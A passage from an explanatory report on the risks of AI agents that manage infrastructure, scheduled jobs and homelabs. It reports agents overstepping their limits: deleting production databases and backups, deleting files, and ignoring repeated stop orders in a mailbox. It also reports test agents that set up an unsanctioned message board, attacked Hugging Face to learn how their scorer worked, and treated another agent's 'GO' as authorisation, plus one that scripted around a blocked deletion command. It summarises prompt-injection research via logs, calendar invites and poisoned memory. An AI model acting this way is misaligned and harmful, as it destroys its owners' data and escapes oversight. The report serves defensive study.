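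The agent's reasoning would have been sound with the earlier state file. The missing file had led only to duplicate resources, although Fortune attributes the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. Production was at risk once the accurate state file was in a folder that Grigorev and the agent were treating as disposable. The list that Terraform shows before a deletion would have included the course database, but the command ran with auto-approve, so Terraform did not wait for anyone to confirm.

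Grigorev was calm at first because AWS saved a copy of the database, called a snapshot, every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the snapshots were gone too, because Terraform had sent AWS a request to delete everything, including the automated backups. He had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill to get urgent technical help. AWS found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. As at PocketOS two months later, only the hosting company could recover the data.

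Grigorev blames himself, not the agent. He says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. But the agent unpacked the file, and Grigorev agreed to the deletion without knowing the file was there. Both accounts are his own, and they differ slightly. In the interview, but not in the other account, he says he told the agent to show him a list before it deleted anything.

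He then moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. He turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS, and he keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job tests the latest backup by restoring it to a new database and running a query on it. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

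Deletion protection mainly prevents accidents, because anyone with enough permission, including an agent with Grigorev's credentials, can switch it off. He mentions a story from social media about an agent that was blocked from using a deletion command and wrote a small program to do the same thing. He concludes that for serious systems, the agent should have no way to reach production. He has since moved the new site to its own Terraform project but kept both sites in one AWS account, because he works alone and considers full separation too much effort.

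### Kiro and the outage at AWS

AWS had a 13-hour outage in December 2025, and the cause is still in dispute. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report that AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

The Financial Times relied on four unnamed sources. One of them, a senior AWS employee, said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI coding tool*. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* explains that Kiro had inherited the permissions of the engineer in charge, which were broader than intended. As a result, the deletion went ahead without the approval from several people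 that AWS normally requires for major changes.

Engineers who use infrastructure as code often replace a faulty server instead of repairing it, so rebuilding an environment is not a strange idea. It causes little disruption on staging, but on production, customers have to wait until the new environment works.

Amazon replied the day after the report, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage at AWS "entirely false". Engadget reports that the company also described the involvement of AI tools as a coincidence.

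Both sides accept that an interruption occurred in December, that an AI tool was involved and that somebody had set the permissions wrongly. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a more specific duration, and does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The two sides disagree about whether the agent's choice was a cause and whether there was a second outage.

The permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose it. Amazon points out that an engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment. But an engineer might have tried a smaller repair first. AWS's internal report could show what the engineers asked Kiro to do, what the agent had read and whether anyone expected the deletion. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never made that report public. Even the full record would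 describe only one event. To test whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence, AWS could give the same fault and permissions to a group of engineers and to repeated runs of Kiro, then compare how often each deleted the environment.

Amazon has an interest in the answer because it sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, its leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use, but the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon's main remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, makes sense under either explanation, since a second person could stop a bad deletion whether an engineer or an agent proposed it.

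A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages at Amazon's online shop. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI, though Amazon's systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Ordinary automation can do far more damage than Kiro did. Amazon blamed a bug in automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, among others.

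### 48,218 files behind 614 links

In September 2026, an agent on a single Windows computer also wrongly treated live data as disposable. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in 103 seconds.

The Ukrainian news site Internetua gives the most detail. The developer was working on software that analyses historical prices of stock options and had given the agent 11 repair tasks. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. For the last, the agent had to clear out the old test environment and rebuild it.

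That environment contained 614 junctions, Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be in the current one, and they led to the developer's live files. A safe clean-up would have removed the links and left the folders they pointed to, but the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted their contents. It deleted roughly 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. According to the summary of *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the fault was in a script the agent had written.

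The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which still listed thousands of file names but had lost the files' contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. The script could not have reached a copy on a service such as GitHub.

All these reports are based on one Reddit post that is no longer on the site, and the developer's account is the only source for the exact numbers. The mechanism is plausible, and a person writing a clean-up script could make the same error. The agent deleted more than 450 live files a second, too fast for anyone watching to have prevented most of the loss. The instruction to leave the originals alone did not help because the agent was deleting what it took to be the copy. If it had used a Windows account without permission to change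 the live folder, the deletions there would have failed.

### Logs and measurements that mislead

An operations agent learns about a server's condition mainly from telemetry: logs, metrics such as memory use, and traces that follow a request from one program to the next. It can make mistakes simply because this evidence is confusing. *SREGym* (2026) tested agents on simulated failures in cloud systems. The agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the problems and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model.

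When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, diagnosis got worse for every combination of agent and model. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was investigating. Repairs were affected less because agents often checked their own work and dropped a wrong explanation.

One safeguard is to compare different kinds of telemetry. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and other IT systems, proposes calculating how far logs, metrics and traces disagree. The operator sets a limit using data known to be clean, and the agent treats anything above it as inconsistent. Such a check might have caught Gilfoyle's false warning about file descriptors, which the homelab's other readings contradicted. But the survey notes that sources can agree and still be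 wrong, such as when they all depend on the same faulty sensor.

Outsiders can also deliberately influence telemetry, because many systems record what visitors send them when a request fails. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), assuming the attacker could reach only a system's public side. The attacker's false entries contained a believable but wrong explanation for a fault, along with a matching repair. Agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could then choose a harmful repair, such as replacing a program with an older version that has a known security flaw. A person asked to confirm the repair might agree because it looks like routine maintenance.

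Prompt-injection filters from Microsoft and Meta did not reliably stop these attacks. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a defence that cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it. Telemetry has a regular structure, and text from users seldom matters for finding a fault, so the defence can remove most of what an attacker controls. In their tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. It would probably hinder agents more when only a particular user's input triggers a fault, because the agent might need to see that input.

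Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, measured how much the choice of model and the operator's instructions matter. Shah gave eight models cloud logs and error reports containing planted instructions, with 160 trials per model for each version of the operator's prompt. The test system intercepted every command, so nothing ran. The tests also included logs with no attack, some of which described repairs already finished. The table shows five of the models. In the first three columns of results, the operator had asked the model to investigate and fix problems.

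| Model | Tried to run the planted command | Tried to run any dangerous command | Tried to run a dangerous command after reading harmless logs | Tried to run the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
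| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried to run a planted command, but it proposed other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the trials with planted text, even though it recognised the attack in 72% of trials. It proposed none in the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text apparently influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with logs containing planted text, so much of the danger may have come from its own readiness to make changes.

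Commercial filters also offered little protection here. Microsoft's filter detected 1 of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts when they weren't in a log. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. Telling the model only to report worked much better, and it also eliminated the dangerous commands after harmless logs. But an agent with that instruction can't repair anything, and Llama still tried to run the planted command in almost a third of trials.

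Shah recommends giving the agent read-only tools or requiring a person to confirm any change. A separate program could also judge the risk of each proposed command, whether or not anyone has detected an attack. The percentages may not carry over to commercial products. Shah wrote all the planted texts by hand, identified dangerous commands with fixed patterns that nobody had validated, and did not test any company's finished operations agent.

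### Watching Azure's agent at work

An attacker may be able to exploit an agent's access without misleading the agent. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), the official record of a flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, states that improper authentication let unauthorised attackers obtain information over a network. Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) reports that Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave AI, discovered the flaw. It had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and let outsiders follow the agent's activity as it worked, including its exchanges with users.

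PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)* reports that the material visible to eavesdroppers could include credentials. Limiting the agent's actions offered no protection, because an eavesdropper never had to give it a command. Even with read-only access or in review mode, the agent would still have displayed what it found. Halo Security describes another flaw in the same agent that let someone who already had some access gain greater privileges.

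Microsoft fixed the eavesdropping flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But the fix could not invalidate any password that an outsider had already copied, so a customer whose agent had displayed credentials before the fix would still have to replace them.

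## What risks come from agents that run on schedules or unattended?

Grigorev could stop Claude Code partway through creating unwanted servers because he was watching it. Nobody is watching when a scheduled job starts at 3 a.m. The agent may have the same credentials as during the day, but nobody decides whether it is a good time to run it or sees what it reads.

| What starts the agent | Example | What the owner sees |
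|---|---|---|
| A timetable | Gilfoyle's four daily rounds of checks | A report afterwards |
| An event, such as an alert | An Azure incident response plan | A request for approval or a report afterwards |
| A "heartbeat", which wakes the agent at intervals to look for work | OpenClaw checking a mailbox | Often nothing |

A mistake in a scheduled job can repeat before anyone notices it. If an hourly clean-up starts deleting the wrong files at six on Friday evening, it will have run more than 60 times by nine on Monday morning. An ordinary script can do this too, but a month of good runs is weaker evidence that an agent will keep working correctly, because it may choose differently the next time. Automatic retries may not help. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which agents that just tried again repeated the same underlying error.

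### Reading in the background

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the heartbeat in a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, in which a timer sends the agent a prompt. The model processes this prompt like a message from its owner. The agent then works through a list of things to check, such as email or unfinished tasks, and may use its tools. If it finds nothing the owner needs to know, it replies with a fixed code and OpenClaw hides the reply. By default, the owner doesn't see the tool calls either.

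The heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation with the agent, so whatever the agent reads in the background can influence its later answers. In the researchers' example, an email apparently from a colleague recommends a particular version of some software. The owner never opens the email, but days later asks the agent to install the software, and the agent picks that version. The email contains no instruction to the agent, so a prompt injection filter would have little to detect.

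To measure the effect, the researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network used mostly by AI agents, and planted false posts there. The posts misled the agent later in the same session in up to 61% of cases. The agent saved the false claims to its long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and they influenced its behaviour in a new session in up to 76%. False claims had the most influence when many other users seemed to agree with them. Some still reached later sessions when the researchers mixed them with ordinary posts, as on a real site.

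These figures are maximums for one early version. A fix proposed in February would remove from the session's record any heartbeat runs that found nothing important, but background reading and conversation would still share a session. A timed job that starts a new session for each run avoids this problem, unless it reads notes saved by earlier runs.

### What stored memory carries forward

A model doesn't remember earlier sessions by itself, so the program around it saves notes and adds some of them to the model's input later. A note may then look like the agent's own knowledge, even if someone else wrote the original text.

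Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions planted there, and recalled them on other websites. The attacker never had direct access to the agent's memory. Saved notes can also lose their restrictions when a program merges them, so that "a customer asked for refunds without approval" might become "refunds need no approval". Researchers found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. When they labelled each note with how much authority its source had, the resulting unauthorised actions stopped.

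Accurate notes can become dangerous when the systems they describe change. If an agent has noted that a server is only for testing and the company later moves its online shop there, a nightly clean-up that relies on the note could wipe the shop. In another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, after earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory. Agents stayed accurate when the memory system withdrew contradicted notes, but that works only if the agent learns of the change.

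### A calendar invitation that controlled a home

A calendar also brings in text from outside, because other people can send invitations. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions for Google's assistant Gemini in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini to summarise the week, it read the invitation and could then follow the instructions.

In the demonstrations, the assistant opened the windows of an apartment, switched on its boiler and turned off the lights. Nassi and colleagues' project page also lists deleting calendar events, starting a video stream and stealing emails. According to Android Authority, an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant, could set off a device. The user would then have no obvious reason to connect the open window with the invitation.

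The user still had to ask for the summary. An agent that prepares one every morning would read the invitation without being asked, and the owner might be asleep when the agent acted.

The researchers reported the attack to Google in February 2025, and the company worked with them on fixes before they published. Particle.news' *Google Reinforces Gemini Defenses After Calendar Invite Promptware Attack* lists the fixes as confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, filtering of the assistant's output, and models that detect suspicious prompts. An unattended agent would have to wait for someone to confirm a sensitive action. That wait is appropriate for controlling a window or a boiler, but not for an urgent repair.

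Later tests suggest that newer models resist published attacks of this type better, though not completely. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as offline tests, including twelve prompt-injection attacks on commercial products. The five models they tested, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The researchers then reran eight of the attacks, adding missing product details to some. At most four succeeded against any of the five models, while five succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini. The simulations used the researchers' own agent program, so they don't show how well Google's fixes protect Gemini users.

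### The mailbox that OpenClaw emptied

In 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, lost emails to her own AI agent, with no attacker involved. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without her approval.

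Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it to stop three times within three minutes, but the agent carried on. Wang and colleagues report that more than 200 emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them.

Yue says the real inbox was so large that the program had to shorten the conversation and lost her instruction. She isn't sure that this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed some.

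*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested her explanation by giving a similar task and instruction to an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the program shortened the conversation. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

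The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived the shortening (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it was lost (37%). When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after the shortening, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This supports Yue's account, but it also shows that an agent can delete emails even when it still has the instruction. ROGUE-AI, the other Wang team's collection of rebuilt incidents, recorded no harm in 30 runs of its own version with the newer GPT-5.6-luna, so the danger depends on the model and on details of the set-up.

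Yue was watching the agent and still couldn't stop it by sending it messages. Shutting down the program or revoking its access to the mailbox doesn't depend on how the model responds to a message, but someone has to be there to do it.

### Why long sessions lose instructions

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears the limit, the program usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, deletes the old conversation and continues from the summary. An agent that runs all night may repeat this process, called compaction, many times.

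*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what these summaries leave out. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access and no solution derived from the original. The summary prompt explicitly asked the model to keep constraints, but on average about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns.

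The models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, such as the goal. It can recover its progress from files on the disk. It can also continue without a rule against using the internet, but that rule may exist only in the conversation.

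The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, where users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. For an agent with access to production, the last group includes the most important instructions. The loss is hard to notice because compacting earlier and more often made little difference to how well two of the newer models did their tasks. Salle and colleagues didn't find that lost rules caused cheating, which began before the first compaction in their runs.

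Overall, 81% of instructions survived in those real sessions, whereas *Lost in Context Compaction* reports an average of 17%. Its main tests were harsher, usually placing one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other material. Two of the methods tested also shortened the text without writing a summary, and they kept no instructions. With 10,000 tokens, some methods kept about 90% on one dataset. Yue's experience fits this result, so a trial on a small mailbox or a short log can't show whether an agent will still follow its instructions on the full one.

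Instructions can also lose their effect while they are still in the conversation, because models make less use of text far back in a long input. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from instructions being deleted during compaction. It also describes an attack in which an outsider influences the compaction summary so that it omits a legitimate rule, without needing the agent to follow a new instruction.

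One remedy is to store the user's rules separately and add them back after every summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept more than 90% of instructions this way. Putting a rule in the agent's standing instructions instead of the chat can have a similar effect, since the program in Salle and colleagues' tests supplied those again after each compaction. But even if a rule survives, the program may not enforce it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the program. If Yue's agent had only had permission to read her mail, it could not have changed her mailbox even after losing the instruction.

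### When test agents attacked Hugging Face

Companies often run several agents on the same network, and these may influence each other through services that nobody meant them to use for communication. In the best-documented case, which is extreme, OpenAI was testing in July 2026 whether its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages.

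OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note on this service asking others for a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July after an outage, which happened to erase the board. Within days, agents stuck on their test tasks had found a way to create a new one. An OpenAI team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage didn't know what it meant.

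METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board in less than a week. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, which show that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

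About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most already had the answers to their tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found those answers. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

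According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had changed its public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. Agents had also gained administrator access to a research cluster there.

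Some agents influenced others without authority over them. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period the investigators examined and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. The companies' accounts and METR's agree on the main events.

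### How far this applies to ordinary scheduled agents

Wang and colleagues recreated the first step of the incident on a small scale. They put 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because the key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule prohibited using it.

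Of the 35 stuck agents, 11 posted requests for their key, the first of them 62 seconds after the run began. In the matched control, the file listed a read-only copy of a service instead, and none of the 70 agents posted on the board, though it was still running. In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other agents, and 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so it can't show whether the rule made any difference.

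No agent got its key, because the agents that held the keys never opened the board. Asking for help is harmless in itself, and the experiment didn't test whether the agents would go on to attack anyone. But it shows that a fairly small model can start using an unassigned channel if it is stuck and the channel is easy to find.

The attack is much less likely to happen with an agent that runs nightly backups or manages a homelab. It involved an unusually capable and persistent internal model, tasks that called for breaking into software, and very long runs. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it includes in its products for customers. In a later OpenAI test on its own models, using ChatGPT's usual program and instructions reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in the best case. A company that builds its own scheduled agent may not have the same protections.

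The conditions that started the communication are more common. Scheduled agents also get tasks they can't complete, for example because a password has expired, and they often share package stores, ticket systems or notes. The screenshot leak that Glow found also spread between agents, without any attack or impossible task.

An operator can let a scheduled agent stop when it can't finish a task. For example, a backup agent that lacks a key could report the problem and wait until morning. If the operator instead tells it to keep trying until the backup succeeds, it may look for another key, as the PocketOS agent did.

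## How do the risks differ between a homelab and a company?

In a homelab, one person usually decides what an agent may do, gives it the permissions and repairs any damage. A company splits these jobs among several people, which adds checks but also creates accounts and agents that nobody keeps track of. The table describes common arrangements, not measured averages.

| | Homelab | Company |
|---|---|---|
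| Administrator rights | The owner has all of them and can pass them to an agent within minutes | Different people hold different rights, but some accounts have far more than they need |
| Network | Servers, laptops and televisions often share one network | Offices, staging and production usually have separate networks with some connections between them |
| Review of changes | The owner, or nobody | A second person for important changes, unless somebody's permissions let them skip the review |
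| Backups | Often in the same house and within reach of the owner's login | Often in a separate account or location that other staff manage |
| At night | The owner is asleep | Larger companies have an engineer on call |
| Cost of a loss | Photos, documents and weeks of unpaid work, sometimes with no other copy | Income, customers' data and possibly legal claims |

Many small companies are closer to the homelab column. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, an agent could delete the live database and every recent backup that the owner could see, and only the hosting company could recover the data. By contrast, Mario's homelab, where Gilfoyle runs, has central logs, a firewall and an approval procedure. A failure at a company can still harm people outside it, whereas a failed home server affects one household. The data loss at PocketOS left people at rental counters without a booking.

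### What one owner's agent could reach

In August 2026, Virtualization Howto's *I Connected AI to My Home Lab* described how Brandon Lee, an engineer who runs the site, connected agents to his homelab through MCP servers. One of them managed Proxmox, which runs virtual machines and containers on a physical server. Lee was at first excited about what the agents could find out, but then realised that they could also do whatever the MCP server's Proxmox token permitted, which might include deleting virtual machines or creating users.

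Most of what Lee wanted from an agent required only reading, such as finding the virtual machines that used the most memory. He points out that a small change can make a harmless request dangerous. An agent can list all snapshots older than 30 days with a read-only account, but it needs much broader permissions to delete them. Lee therefore starts with a read-only account and adds individual permissions once he trusts a task.

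Lee also worried about file access. Giving an agent the whole home folder so that no request fails for lack of permission may also give it login keys for other servers, downloaded passwords and a history of typed commands. He limits the agent to the folder of the project it is working on.

One homelab owner wants to be able to cut off an MCP server at once, without spending twenty minutes working out which programs use it and where its keys are. If the server has its own token, he can revoke that token, and the agent loses access to Proxmox even if it is still running. This is easier at home, where he can switch everything off and fix it at the weekend. In a company, revoking a shared token may stop a service that other people depend on.

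Lee's article is evidence of how much access an enthusiast can give an agent without noticing, but he reports no damage, so the article doesn't show how often such access causes harm.

### Read-only tools with an administrator's key

Some homelab tools start in read-only mode but encourage the owner to give them a key that lets them change everything. PyPI's *pmox* documents a command-line program, still in an early version, for managing Proxmox with an agent. By default, pmox changes nothing. The agent has to add one option to the command to start a virtual machine, and a second option to delete a virtual machine.

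The same instructions advise homelab owners to turn off a Proxmox setting called "Privilege Separation", so that the token inherits all the permissions of the user who created it. In the sample configuration, that user is root, the administrator. Turning the setting off saves the owner from having to choose permissions for the token, but it means that only pmox enforces the read-only limit. An agent with shell access could add the two options itself, or read the token from the configuration file and send requests to Proxmox directly.

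According to the documentation, an agent "cannot change anything" without the options. This is true of commands sent through pmox, and the restriction should prevent many accidents. But it would not stop an agent from using the token through another program to finish its task or follow a stranger's instructions. The owner could prevent this by giving the token a read-only role, since Proxmox would then refuse any change, whichever program requested it.

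Glama's *Homelab MCP Server* describes a different project, whose sample settings have the same weakness. They start the server at a read-only level but give it a Proxmox token that belongs to root. By contrast, Pkg Stats' *homelab-mcp-server* lists a Proxmox tool whose developer describes it as "least-privilege by default", with a backup before every change.

### Does one homelab server have 56 dangerous tools?

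PolicyLayer's catalogue entry *Homelab* (checked on 2 July 2026) lists 126 tools for one homelab MCP server and warns that 56 of them "can modify or destroy data without limits". PolicyLayer offers a gateway that filters agents' tool calls, so it has an interest in making the server look dangerous.

The total of 126 is plausible for that date. Pkg Stats' *homelab-mcp* has a June copy of the project's description, for version 2.4.0, which advertises "65+ tools" but lists 112. The November copy in Glama's *homelab-mcp* lists 170. Somebody who approved this server in June and kept updating it would therefore have given the agent dozens more tools by November.

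The figure of 56 is less reliable. PolicyLayer adds 12 tools that it considers destructive to 44 that write data or run something. The 44 include one that looks up performance measurements and one that sends the owner a chat message, neither of which can destroy data. PolicyLayer also errs in the other direction by listing as read-only a tool that puts a TV download on a blocklist.

The number of tools is also a poor measure of the possible damage. Most of the 126 manage films, series, music and books, and an agent that removes a musician from the library causes only a nuisance. Two others run shell commands on the owner's servers. One of these works on the Proxmox host, which controls all the virtual machines, so it could do more harm than all the media tools combined.

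"Without limits" is an exaggeration, because the shell tools block some destructive commands, such as formatting a disk, according to the project's description. This limit is weak because an agent can often get the same result with a different command. By November, the project had added better limits for part of the media library. Several tools first show a preview of a bulk change. A restricted version of the server also asks a person to approve it, then checks that nothing has changed in the meantime.

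PolicyLayer's warning does not mention that, by default, the server doesn't verify the identity of the machines it logs in to. This check is off because homelab machines often change their identity keys, but the owner can turn it on. Without it, an attacker already on the home network, perhaps through a badly secured camera, could pose as the Proxmox host and collect any password the owner had set.

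### Why Proxmox users distrusted Proximo

On the Proxmox forum in 2026, broadway, in *[Community project] Proximo*, asked other members to criticise a new program that connects agents to Proxmox. broadway normally runs it with a read-only token, so Proxmox itself enforces the restriction, whereas pmox relies mainly on its own read-only mode.

If the owner allows changes, Proximo first produces a plan listing the exact operation and its consequences. Before deleting a storage area, for example, it lists the virtual machines that would lose a disk and those that would no longer start. It takes snapshots before risky changes if the storage supports them, and it keeps a log in which later tampering can be detected. Running commands inside containers is off by default because it gives the agent nearly full administrator rights.

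broadway was open about how new the program was. It had 145 tools, and the tests for many of them used a simulated Proxmox instead of a real one. An AI had also written much of the code.

The members who replied were mostly unconvinced, and their first concern was the program rather than the agent. The program was new, they didn't know its developer, and it would hold a key to every virtual machine. broadway answered that the code was public and the releases were signed. A signature proves who published a release, but not that it is safe. Later in *[Community project] Proximo*, a member objected that xz, a widely used compression tool, had also had public code and signed releases. A contributor had helped maintain xz politely for years before a backdoor appeared in it.

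This objection applies to any small homelab project. A company might have a security team examine such a program before anyone installs it. A homelab owner can read the code, trust a stranger or decide not to install it.

Another member argued that an agent with a read-only token is just a complicated monitoring script, while an agent that can make changes might misunderstand its own plan. broadway conceded that a script is better for a known check, but said an agent helps when the owner does not know where to look for a fault. Gilfoyle found a chat bot that kept crashing, which suggests that read-only access can be useful, although a monitoring script could have caught that too.

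broadway replied that a person is supposed to read the plan before confirming a change. Proximo's code requires a plan to exist, but broadway acknowledged that an owner could let the agent confirm its own changes. In that case, the plan protects the owner only if the agent understands it. Even when the owner confirms the change, there is no colleague to notice what the owner missed.

Members also disagreed about who needs such a program. One said that Proxmox takes almost none of an owner's time, and another said that people who don't know how to run it should use simpler home server software. broadway accepted that an expert with one server works faster by hand, but hoped to protect beginners who would use an agent anyway. Beginners often have the most to gain from an agent at home but are the least able to check its work. They may not be able to judge a plan that lists storage areas and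 network settings, for example.

### Open agents and malicious skills

Home routers normally block connections that start from the internet. An owner who wants to reach an agent while travelling may open a path through the router or rent a server with a public address, and strangers can then find the agent too.

In their 2026 audit of OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues cite another study that found tens of thousands of agents exposed online and open to remote code execution, meaning a stranger could make them run programs. That study's count does not separate agents in homes from those in companies.

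Scanners count agents by sending a request to many addresses and recording which ones answer like an agent. One agent may appear under several addresses. Researchers may be able to tell from the reply that the version has a known flaw, but they usually can't tell whether an attacker has used the flaw, whether the agent holds any valuable credentials, or whether the machine is a trap that other researchers set up. The count therefore doesn't show that anyone broke in. Proving that would require the owner's logs or the stolen data.

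The scans also miss some dangers. An agent behind a home router is invisible from outside, but it can still read a malicious email or install a malicious skill. Zhang and colleagues mention more than 300 malicious skills in public collections such as ClawHub, where OpenClaw users find add-ons. They also cite another study that found hundreds of other skills that leaked credentials through the text passed to the model.

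These are counts of published skills, not of victims, since a skill may have had thousands of users or none before someone removed it. A company can limit its employees to a list of approved skills if it manages their computers and knows which agents run on them. In a homelab, the person who wants a skill also approves it.

### Agents that a company doesn't know about

An employee can install an agent on a work laptop without asking anyone, much as a homelab owner would. The company can't update an agent it doesn't know about or include it in an investigation. It also may not know which credentials to replace when the agent's maker announces a flaw.

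The screenshots that Glow found, mostly under employees' personal usernames, show how easily this kind of activity escapes notice. The agents may still have been approved, because a company could have bought one without knowing where it was putting screenshots.

Approved agents become riskier as staff connect them to more business services. Suppose a sales manager links an agent to her email, the customer list and the contract archive. Anyone can email her, so a stranger's message could influence an agent that can read every contract. Gilfoyle is connected to many services too, but they all belong to Mario. The manager's agent can expose information that belongs to customers and to colleagues who had no say in the connection.

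Suppose she then moves to another department. The company removes her from the sales group, but the agent may have its own token for the contract archive, and that token keeps working until somebody revokes it. Homelab owners forget tokens too, but they know who created them. In a company, the person who created the token may have left, and the remaining staff may hesitate to revoke it in case something important stops working. GitGuardian's retest of old leaked credentials suggests that many owners don't revoke credentials even after they become public.

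A company's rules protect it only if its permissions enforce them. In the Financial Times account of the Kiro outage, the change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the agent's inherited permissions let it make the change without that approval.

### Binance: an internal AI tool in the attackers' hands

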